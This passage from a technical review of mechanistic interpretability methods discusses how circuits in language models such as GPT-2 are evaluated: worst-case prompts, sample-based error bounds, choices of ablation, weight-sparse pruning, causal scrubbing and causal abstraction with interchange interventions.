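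This reliably separated different tasks. A GPT-2 dataset of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts split into seven groups, each containing only one task. The circuits worked on their own group's task but hardly at all on the other. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random. The resulting circuits all worked on both tasks, so dividing the data isn't enough to produce the separation.

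The results within a single task were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups. The circuits clearly specialised in different variants for four of these pairs, and weakly for a fifth. Random splits produced such specialisation for two. For all the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues had also set the number of groups within a task themselves, because their automatic criterion formed too many.

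Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ. A researcher can use a group as a warning that an average combines two patterns. A group is harder to use as the domain of a claim, because it is a set of prompts without a description. The researcher still has to work out what the prompts have in common, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to a group.

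### Averages and worst cases

A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail badly on some ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits, for IOI, comparing years and completing Python documentation. They measured the KL divergence from model to circuit on a million pairs of prompts per task, with resample ablation. The original studies had used closely matched pairs. In IOI, for instance, both sentences mentioned the same place and object. One of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests used matched pairs, and the other allowed any two of the task's prompts to form a pair.

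| Circuit | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Matched pairs: largest | Any pair: mean | Any pair: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Comparison of years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With matched pairs, the IOI circuit's largest divergence was about 15 times its mean. In one of the sentences with the highest divergence, Brandon and Rachel "had a lot of fun at the garden", and then "Rachel gave a kiss to". The model's top prediction is "Brandon". The circuit predicts "Rachel" and gives it at least 500 times the probability of "Brandon", so it would also fail this prompt under the logit difference.

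uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI sentences often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. That is only a hypothesis, and their list contains another pattern. All ten of the worst matched sentences use the same template, the one about having a lot of fun somewhere.

Allowing any pair raised the divergences greatly. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test by noting that, in Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, nothing depends on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and in several of the worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them", so some of the increase comes from words other than the two names. The circuit for comparing years did best on this test. Its worst cases had a late starting year such as 1694 and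 a replacement prompt with an early one such as 1601, and even there the circuit's top prediction matched the model's.

These maxima come from random sampling, not a systematic search for bad inputs, so the true worst cases may be worse. But an extreme score can also result from how a measure is defined. Wu and colleagues measured how far the ratio of the circuit's effect to the model's effect departs from 1. They found departures of 20 or more on some prompts, and on most of these the model's own effect was close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the departure is |1 − 21| = 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.20. KL divergence doesn't use this ratio, so this objection doesn't apply to the figures in the table.

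### What a sample supports

Suppose a circuit agrees with the model on 512 prompts drawn at random. If the true rate of disagreement were q, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent prompts would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 512, q is 0.58%, so with 95% confidence, the circuit disagrees with the model on at most about 0.6% of prompts from that distribution. Reducing the bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts without an error, and reducing it to 0.01% requires about 30,000.

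uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result, which bounds any percentile of the divergence. With 59 independent samples, for example, there is a 95% chance that the largest divergence in the sample is at least as large as the true 95th percentile. They also caution that their million "any pair" cases aren't independent, since they come from combining 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones. For the purpose of the bound, they count them as 1,000 samples.

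The bound on errors applies only to the distribution that produced the prompts. Suppose 0.5% of the sentences in that distribution are passive and the circuit fails on exactly those. A sample of 512 prompts would contain no passive sentence about 8% of the time, and the circuit would then get a perfect score. Its error rate of 0.5% would be within the bound, but on text in which half the sentences were passive, it would fail half the time.

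The bound also assumes that the researcher chose the circuit before drawing the prompts. If 20 unrelated circuits each had an error rate of 0.58%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would make no errors on its own 512 prompts. Reporting only that circuit would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Choosing the domain afterwards

Researchers can also adjust the domain to suit the circuit. Let A(C) be the set of all inputs on which circuit C agrees with the model. If they define the domain D as A(C), then "C agrees with the model on every input in D" is true by definition for any circuit, including one with no edges. For example, a circuit that always outputs "single quote" is wrong on half of Somani's 1,280 prompts. If researchers restrict the domain to the other 640, the same circuit is right on all of them, and a computer could prove it.

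Dropping a template because the circuit does badly on it is a milder version of the same move. The narrower claim may be true and even useful, but the prompts used to decide which templates to keep can't also serve as evidence for that claim.

A domain can depend on the model without being circular. Franco and colleagues traced circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly, a condition anyone can check before a circuit exists. This restriction narrows the claim by excluding the model's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular circuit will succeed.

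Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the collection of samples that engage the same circuit, rather than relying on human judgement about which prompts belong together. Under this definition, "the model uses one circuit for this task" is true by definition. Researchers would still have to find out how large each collection is and whether anyone can describe it without first running the search. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

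A failure can still be a good reason to narrow a claim. After seeing the results for kisses and necklaces, a researcher might restrict the IOI circuit to sentences about other objects. Anyone can tell whether a new sentence fits that restriction without running the circuit, so a fresh sample could show the narrower claim to be false. The dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has only eight objects, though, so the fresh sample should include untested ones.

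## What replaces the parts of the model left out

While a circuit runs, it still receives activations from the rest of the model, and the ablation determines what information those activations contain. The circuit doesn't have to compute any information it already receives this way. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the ablation partly defines the task.

### Which abilities the circuit must supply

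To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next, find the names in the prompt and exclude the one that occurs twice. What replaces the parts of the model outside the circuit determines how much of this the circuit must do by itself.

| Replacement for the omitted activations | What it still tells the circuit | What the circuit must work out |
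|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | That a name is due, which names the prompt contains and which one occurs twice |
| Mean over general text | Only what most text has in common | Nearly as much as with zero |
| Mean over similar sentences with three unrelated names | That a name is due | Which names the prompt contains and which one occurs twice |
| Mean over ordinary IOI sentences | That a name is due and that one name occurs twice | Which names these are |
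| One similar sentence with three unrelated names | That a name is due, along with three wrong names | The same as with the mean over such sentences, despite the wrong names |

The table applies when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so in their test the MLPs could supply further information.

Under zero ablation, the circuit must also include the sources of any constant offsets that later components rely on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that zeroing an activation that supplies such an offset makes the activation look informative, even though replacing it with a typical constant value would do almost no harm.

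A task from Gao and colleagues shows how activations from a similar prompt can supply information that the circuit itself doesn't carry. The model reads code in which a variable starts as either a set or a string, and later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name and differ only in the starting value. If the omitted activations are replaced with those from the other prompt in the pair, the replacements already contain the name, so a circuit can score well without the part that copies it to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues found good scores much easier to get this way, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

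Resample ablation can also understate what a circuit can do alone, because the other prompt can push the model towards a wrong answer. Performance under it is therefore not always an upper bound, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as guessing would. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, neither the model nor the circuit was ever right. Miller and colleagues add that this score doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where recall happens.

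### Six choices within one ablation

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list. The table includes the options Wang and colleagues chose when they tested their IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, a head's separate inputs, or single neurons | Attention heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
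| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, another prompt's activation, or the result of adding noise to the token embeddings | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or the particular positions the circuit specifies | Particular positions |
| Direction | Remove information from a run on a clean prompt, or restore it in a run on a corrupted prompt | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement (everything outside it) | Complement |

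Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The criterion for success depends on the direction of the intervention and on which components it changes. On a clean prompt, ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the behaviour, while ablating the circuit should destroy it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, while restoring those of the rest of the model should not.

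Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit are different tests because they differ in what components outside the circuit can contribute. A restored head sends its clean output to every later component, including those outside the circuit, which can then help produce the right answer. When the researcher ablates every edge outside the circuit, information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

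Mistakes in the code can matter as much as any of these choices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small with a corrected one, which zeroes a head's result before the model projects it into the residual stream. On a copying task, the two versions measured effects that were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

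### What moved the 87%

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% of the logit difference came from one combination of the six choices, and Miller and colleagues tried others.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit. Ablating the edges at the circuit's own token positions tests the circuit as they described it, and gave a median score well over 100%. On a typical prompt, the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This can happen when the omitted parts suppress the answer on balance, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes of its own small circuits of neurons.

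Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Treating all token positions alike also consistently lowered the score.

The score also depended on the number of sentences averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven corrupted sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. This is probably because a small average still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers. That would also help explain why resample ablation, which uses a single sentence, scored lower.

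The order of the names made a difference too. Let A be the right answer and B the repeated name. Counting the answer, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order BABA, whereas "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA. BABA prompts scored systematically higher under the same ablation. The 87% describes a mixture of the two orders, so changing the proportions would change it. (The score also varies greatly between individual prompts and depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages.)

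Miller and colleagues argue that, with other settings, Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less, included different edges and so described a different algorithm. Circuits for tasks other than IOI and in models other than GPT-2 can also be sensitive to such settings. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resample ablation to find circuits for completing Python documentation in newer models from Google and Meta, then tested some of them with mean ablation. A circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. Circuits that still scored well under a different ablation generally kept most of the model's edges, which suggests that the choice of ablation matters more for smaller circuits.

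Some results change little when the replacement value changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail on IOI. It ranks heads by ablating them in combination. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean, resample and random replacements. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 with zero and 0.753 with the mean. How much the replacement value matters therefore depends partly on how the experiment is designed.

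### A model with known wiring

No one knows the true IOI circuit in GPT-2, so a change in score can't show which ablation is right. For this reason, Miller and colleagues also studied two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. These models carry out their programs exactly, and researchers know what each part does.

The X-Proportion model outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head. The MLP identifies each "x", and the head averages the results over the positions up to the current one.

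To know which positions those are, the head reads a positional code directly from the input. One edge carries this code, and the head uses nothing else from that edge. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Zero ablation erases the code. The head can no longer tell which tokens to average over, so the circuit needs the edge.
- Resample ablation replaces the code with an identical one, because the third position has the same code in every prompt. The output stays the same, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.
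- Mean ablation could give either result. An average taken separately at each position preserves the code, but a single average over all positions would erase it.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three search methods, including ACDC. Their list of correct edges contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, so they appeared to miss a correct edge. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the edges needed under resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second compiled model that reverses a sequence.

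Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods to ablate edges instead of nodes, so the results for those two can't be attributed to the replacement value alone. ACDC already ablated edges. Miller and colleagues warn that the same mismatch can distort any comparison that scores search methods against circuits found with a different ablation, including circuits found by hand, such as the one for IOI.

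Each list of edges is correct for a different definition of the task. The edge belongs in the circuit if the task includes working out positions, but can be left out if the positions are given.

### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models are trained, so there is no program to check their circuits against. To find a small circuit, their pruning algorithm fixes each omitted node at its mean over the general training text. This text is Python code of many kinds, so the means contain little information about a particular task. The circuit therefore has to supply more of that information than it would if the means came from the task's own prompts.

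Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed. They conclude that their circuits are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

Gao and colleagues answer the usual objections to mean ablation in their appendix. One is that it can put the model into states that never occur naturally. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the omitted nodes, and that in such cases the unnatural values should harm performance much more often than help it. If so, mean ablation should tend to make circuits look worse than they are. Another objection is that mean ablation removes variation the model may need, which they partly check with the reverse test.

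They call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires, among other things, that each omitted node can take any value it has on the training text without harming the result. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Their pruning procedure also rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits to improve the fit, which they say may not be principled.

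The weak point in their defence is that a pruning algorithm compares many sets of nodes and keeps one with a low loss. If it omitted nodes at random, unnatural values would probably harm performance in most cases. But if the resulting errors happen to lower the loss for some sets, the algorithm will tend to select those sets.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such effects in two-layer weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable, but the circuits also differed from the models in several ways.

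- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to give the required word an average probability above 95%. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit managed without this by keeping only nodes that respond to names and hardly to anything else.
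- Some nodes changed their roles. One responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model.
- Many circuits failed on slightly different prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. All the prompts used for pruning paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that almost always chose the wrong pronoun on such sentences.

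The last problem comes partly from the domain, because the pruning prompts couldn't distinguish the two rules. The ablation also contributed, because with it pruning could produce a circuit that follows a rule the full model evidently doesn't rely on.

Drori also found one way that omitting nodes can help a circuit reach a low loss. Just before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so this step magnifies what remains, and a few nodes that slightly favour the right token can look decisive. When Drori held the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But this change made the circuits generalise better to same-gender sentences in one model and worse in another, so it doesn't solve the problem fully.

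These experiments don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits, because they used zero ablation and different models and tasks. Drori had switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for matching pronouns. A commenter on the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, which leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

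Gao and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. Their circuit for closing nested brackets computes the nesting depth by averaging over the whole context, so they predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, which is good evidence for that circuit but little evidence for the others.

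### Omitted parts that cancel

Suppose one omitted head raises the logit difference in favor of the right name by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the difference unchanged, while removing either one changes it by 2. A test that ablates all omitted parts at once would therefore make both heads look irrelevant, although the model's answer depends on each. A search for small circuits would tend to drop such pairs, because doing so reduces the circuit's size without affecting its score. Gao and colleagues' reverse test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it leaves the omitted nodes in place.

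Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter requirement. Let m_i be the fraction of omitted part i that stays in the model, from 0 for complete removal to 1 for no change. The usual test sets every m_i to 0. The stricter requirement is that the output stays nearly the same for every combination of values between 0 and 1. Checking every combination is impossible in practice, so they use an algorithm that searches for the most damaging one.

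They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, after splitting its weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces that add up to approximately the originals. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search for the pieces behind this prediction tested only complete removal of the others and kept 6 pieces. Another also tested random and worst-case partial removal and kept 150. The table shows the probability of "her" under each test.

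| Pieces kept | Others removed completely | Others removed at random, in part | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form a plausible explanation. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others detect the verb and favour a pronoun. They even work for "The lady lost". But they don't counteract the other pieces that favour different words, and complete removal hides this by removing all of those too. Testing with random removal didn't help much. A search that used it kept 14 pieces, and their result also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

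Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by complete ablation, though they demonstrate it on only a few prompts in one small model. Such small graphs often do better on the task than the full model, which they take as another warning sign. The larger graph also does better than the full model, and they acknowledge that its drop to 0.443 means it is still incomplete.

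Worst-case tests also require choosing how hard to search for the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared the full model with their decomposed version, the KL divergence was 0.83 nats with 20 steps of search and 40.2 nats with 320. A strong enough search can also combine tiny, unstructured effects from many unused parts, so that explanations most people would accept fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

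### Does the question determine the ablation?

One view is that a clearly asked question has only one right ablation. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation to include the mechanism that decides a name is due, and mean ablation to study how the model chooses the name, given that one is due. The X-Proportion example supports this view, because deciding whether positions are part of the task determines which edges belong in the circuit. The way a circuit is described also determines some choices. If the circuit consists of edges at particular token positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions.

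But Miller and colleagues also say that, in other respects, there is often no clearly correct method. The mean over many three-name sentences and the activations from one such sentence both seem to suit the question of how GPT-2 chooses between two names, yet they give different scores. Write f(x, y) for the output on prompt x when the omitted parts have activations y. Three procedures are then possible:

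- Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), the output for the average activations.
- Resample ablation computes f(x, y) for one sampled y.
- Repeating the resampling many times estimates E[f(x, y)], the average output.

If f were linear in y, mean ablation, f(x, E[y]), would equal E[f(x, y)]. Transformers aren't linear, and E[y] may be a combination of activations that no prompt produces. E[f(x, y)] measures exactly how the circuit performs on average while the rest of the model processes an unrelated sentence, and the other two methods approximate this. Mean ablation directly tests whether the circuit can work with fixed, typical inputs.

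A question precise enough to determine the ablation does so largely by describing it. "How does GPT-2 identify indirect objects?" is not that precise, and researchers can reasonably make it more precise in several ways. The second view is therefore the better guide to most published claims.

Circuit size is a poor basis for choosing an ablation method. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces each omitted activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss, and reports smaller circuits with lower losses than earlier ablations gave. This method suits the question of how well a circuit can perform with the most helpful constants. But as Drori's experience with zero ablation suggests, a smaller circuit can also mean that the ablation has made the task easier or distorted the model in a useful way.

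Papers still differ in which ablation they use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests its circuits with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* uses resample ablation throughout, so the circuit sizes it compares are all based on the same kind of ablation. It also states that its edge counts don't imply that a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

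## What counts as computing the same thing

Once a claim specifies the outputs, the inputs and the ablation, anyone can run the circuit and get an answer for each prompt. The claim must also specify what to compare those answers with and when they count as matching.

### Three references

Most studies compare a circuit with the full model, the correct answers or a symbolic program. All three comparisons give the same result on inputs where the model and the program are both right, so the choice matters most where the model makes mistakes.

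| Reference | What agreement shows | What the circuit must do when the model errs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour | Make the same mistake |
| Correct answers | The circuit can do the task | Give the right answer |
| Symbolic program | The circuit's outputs follow a stated rule | Whatever the program does |

GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the IOI prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. A circuit that got every prompt right would agree with the model on only 79.7% of them. Another circuit could have the same accuracy as the model and still agree with it on only 59.4% of prompts, if all the circuit's mistakes fell on prompts the model got right. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains the model.

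Wu and colleagues use the full model as the reference in their work on subject-verb agreement. They measure how much the preference for the right verb changes between a corrupted prompt and a clean one, then divide the circuit's change by the model's. The right answer only determines which verbs they compare. If the model still ranks the wrong verb higher on the clean prompt, a circuit with a perfect score does too.

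A program used as a reference doesn't have to do the task correctly. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit averages the nesting depth over the whole context, and the model closes too few brackets in long lists. A program that took the same average would close brackets poorly but describe that model better than a correct program would.

The reference also limits how strong the claim can be. A list of correct answers has no intermediate steps, so researchers can compare only outputs with it. A model and a program have intermediate values, which researchers can change to see what happens.

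### Four steps of agreement

The table lists four notions of equivalence, from weakest to strongest. Each row includes a pair that is equivalent in that sense but not in the next.

| Step | Requirement | A pair that passes this step and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Both make the same choice on every input in the domain | One prefers the single quote by 3 logits, the other by 0.1 |
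| Same outputs within a tolerance | The outputs differ by at most ε on every input | Two programs that combine three bits in a different order |
| Same response to interventions | The outputs still differ by at most ε after matching changes to intermediate values | Two programs that sort a list by different methods |
| Same algorithm | Both carry out the same procedure | |

In the first pair, one system makes the single quote about 20 times as probable as the double quote, while the other gives the two nearly equal probability. Both rank the single quote higher, but they pass the second step only if the tolerance is at least 2.9 logits.

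The programs in the second pair both decide whether three bits a, b and c contain an odd number of 1s. The operation a ⊕ b gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. One program computes u = a ⊕ b and outputs u ⊕ c. The other computes v = b ⊕ c and outputs a ⊕ v. They give identical outputs on all eight inputs. But if both run on 000 with u and v set to the values they would have on 100, the first outputs 1 because u becomes 1, while the second outputs 0 because v stays 0.

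The third pair of programs checks whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Both programs sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10. One uses quicksort, which repeatedly splits a list around a chosen element, and the other uses mergesort, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones. If the sorted list is the only intermediate value we match, replacing it with another input's sorted list has the same effect on both programs. If we also matched the partly sorted lists, we would see the difference. The third step therefore depends on which intermediate values the claim covers.

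Passing one step doesn't always guarantee passing the steps below it. For example, a tolerance of 0.5 logits preserves the choice between two quotes only when the reference's lead is larger than 0.5.

The usual ablation test reaches the second step at most. Ablating everything outside the circuit is an intervention, but that intervention defines the circuit, and the test then compares only the circuit's outputs with those of the reference. To reach the third step, a test must also intervene inside both the circuit and the reference.

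### Causal scrubbing

Researchers often label the parts of a circuit, for instance by saying that a certain head detects a repeated name. This label implies that swapping the head's activation for one from another prompt with a repeated name should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a systematic test.

A hypothesis in this method consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of human-readable steps, and a mapping from each step to a part of the model. In one example, a model reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, component B computes whether the second is, and component D computes whether at least one of these two numbers is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C don't matter.

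To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output:

1. D should be true on this input. Pick another input at random on which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. Pick a new random input for each that fits, such as (9, 2, 1) for A and (6, 1, 5) for B.
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so replace the other two numbers that A reads with those from a random input. Do the same for B, but keep the second number.
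4. C shouldn't matter, so take its activation from any input.
5. Run the model with all these replacements and compute its loss against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

Redwood Research repeats this for many inputs and compares the average loss with the intact model's. If the hypothesis is right, the two losses should be about equal. A more specific hypothesis implies that more swaps are harmless, so the test is harder to pass.

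Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They first claimed that three attention heads pass the relevant information to the output. Two of these heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. A second claim described how the first two heads get their information, and a third described how the remaining head does. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, adding the second claim to the first gave 88%, adding the third gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The full hypothesis allowed so many swaps that a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the account was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in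 several ways.

They also studied induction heads, which make "B" more likely when the text ends in "A" and "A B" occurred earlier. The simplest account of these heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the performance. Letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other changes, raised this to 86%. The improvement came partly from a less restrictive hypothesis, because some of the changes let information take additional routes, which the procedure no longer scrambled.

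A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always coincide in the dataset, labelling a part with the wrong one allows the same swaps as labelling it with the right one. In Drori's pronoun prompts, for example, "same gender as the first name" and "opposite gender to the second name" were always equivalent, so causal scrubbing on those prompts couldn't show which one a node computed. A hypothesis can also score too well by omitting parts that steer the model away from the right answer. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most.

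The test also compares only average losses, so if the swaps make the model worse on some inputs and better on others, the changes can cancel. The procedure only swaps activations between inputs with exactly the same value of a feature, so it is hard to apply to continuous features.

Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote in a later review that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He thought others had hardly used the method because it makes explanations look bad, and he thought the explanations really were poor. Another commenter replied that some explanations of small models had done well on such tests, including one of a model trained on modular arithmetic.

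### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that shouldn't affect the result. You can also make swaps that should change the output and check whether it changes as predicted. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of such tests and treat causal scrubbing as a special case.

The theory compares a low-level model L, such as a neural network, with a high-level model H, such as a short algorithm. An alignment assigns each variable in H its own group of neurons, with no overlap, and a rule for translating their activations into a value of the variable. Some neurons may be left over. H is an abstraction of L under this alignment if

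τ(L_i) = H_ω(i) for every intervention i that the alignment covers

L_i is the network's full state after intervention i, τ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes Y₁, whether the first pair matches, then Y₂, whether the second does, and finally whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. They set the weights of a small network by hand and assigned four neurons to Y₁ and four others to Y₂. An interchange intervention then works as follows:

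1. Take a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Take a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Its second pair matches.
3. In the algorithm, run the base input but set Y₂ to its value on the source input. Y₁ and Y₂ are now both true, so the output becomes "true".
4. In the network, run the base input but copy in the source input's activations for the four neurons assigned to Y₂. If the alignment is right, the network also outputs "true".

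With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs. Changing Y₁ and Y₂ together requires a base and two sources, which gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. The handmade network matches the algorithm on every permitted intervention.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA measures how often the two agree on ordinary inputs.

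IIA is an average, so it depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Geiger and colleagues leave open the measure of similarity, the distribution of interventions and the statistic that summarises the results. They say the right choices depend on the situation, and that safety may require a perfect match on some inputs but not on others.

A trained network may also spread Y₁ over many neurons that have other functions. Distributed alignment search handles this by rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates and rotating back. It trains the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The trained rotation is part of the test and could in principle supply what the network lacks.

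### What an unrestricted map can match

A rotation is a linear map, so it can't do much computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that some map then matches any algorithm for a task to any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
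2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the model produces on actual inputs, possibly with other such interventions applied. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

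The assumptions suggest how such a map is possible. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variable from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can turn the coordinates back into activations that lead to whichever output the algorithm requires, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, even if the network computes its answer in some other way.

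Sutter and colleagues then trained maps of increasing complexity, up to reversible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small MLP than in earlier layers, while a reversible network gave nearly perfect results in all three. A researcher using only linear maps might therefore conclude that the variables are mainly in the earlier layers. Reversible networks also achieved an IIA of over 80% on an MLP with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

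For IOI, their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. It matched untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the maps could still align them with the algorithm after training, though less accurately. The largest model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map had a near-perfect IIA throughout training. The linear map's IIA followed the model's performance more closely. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

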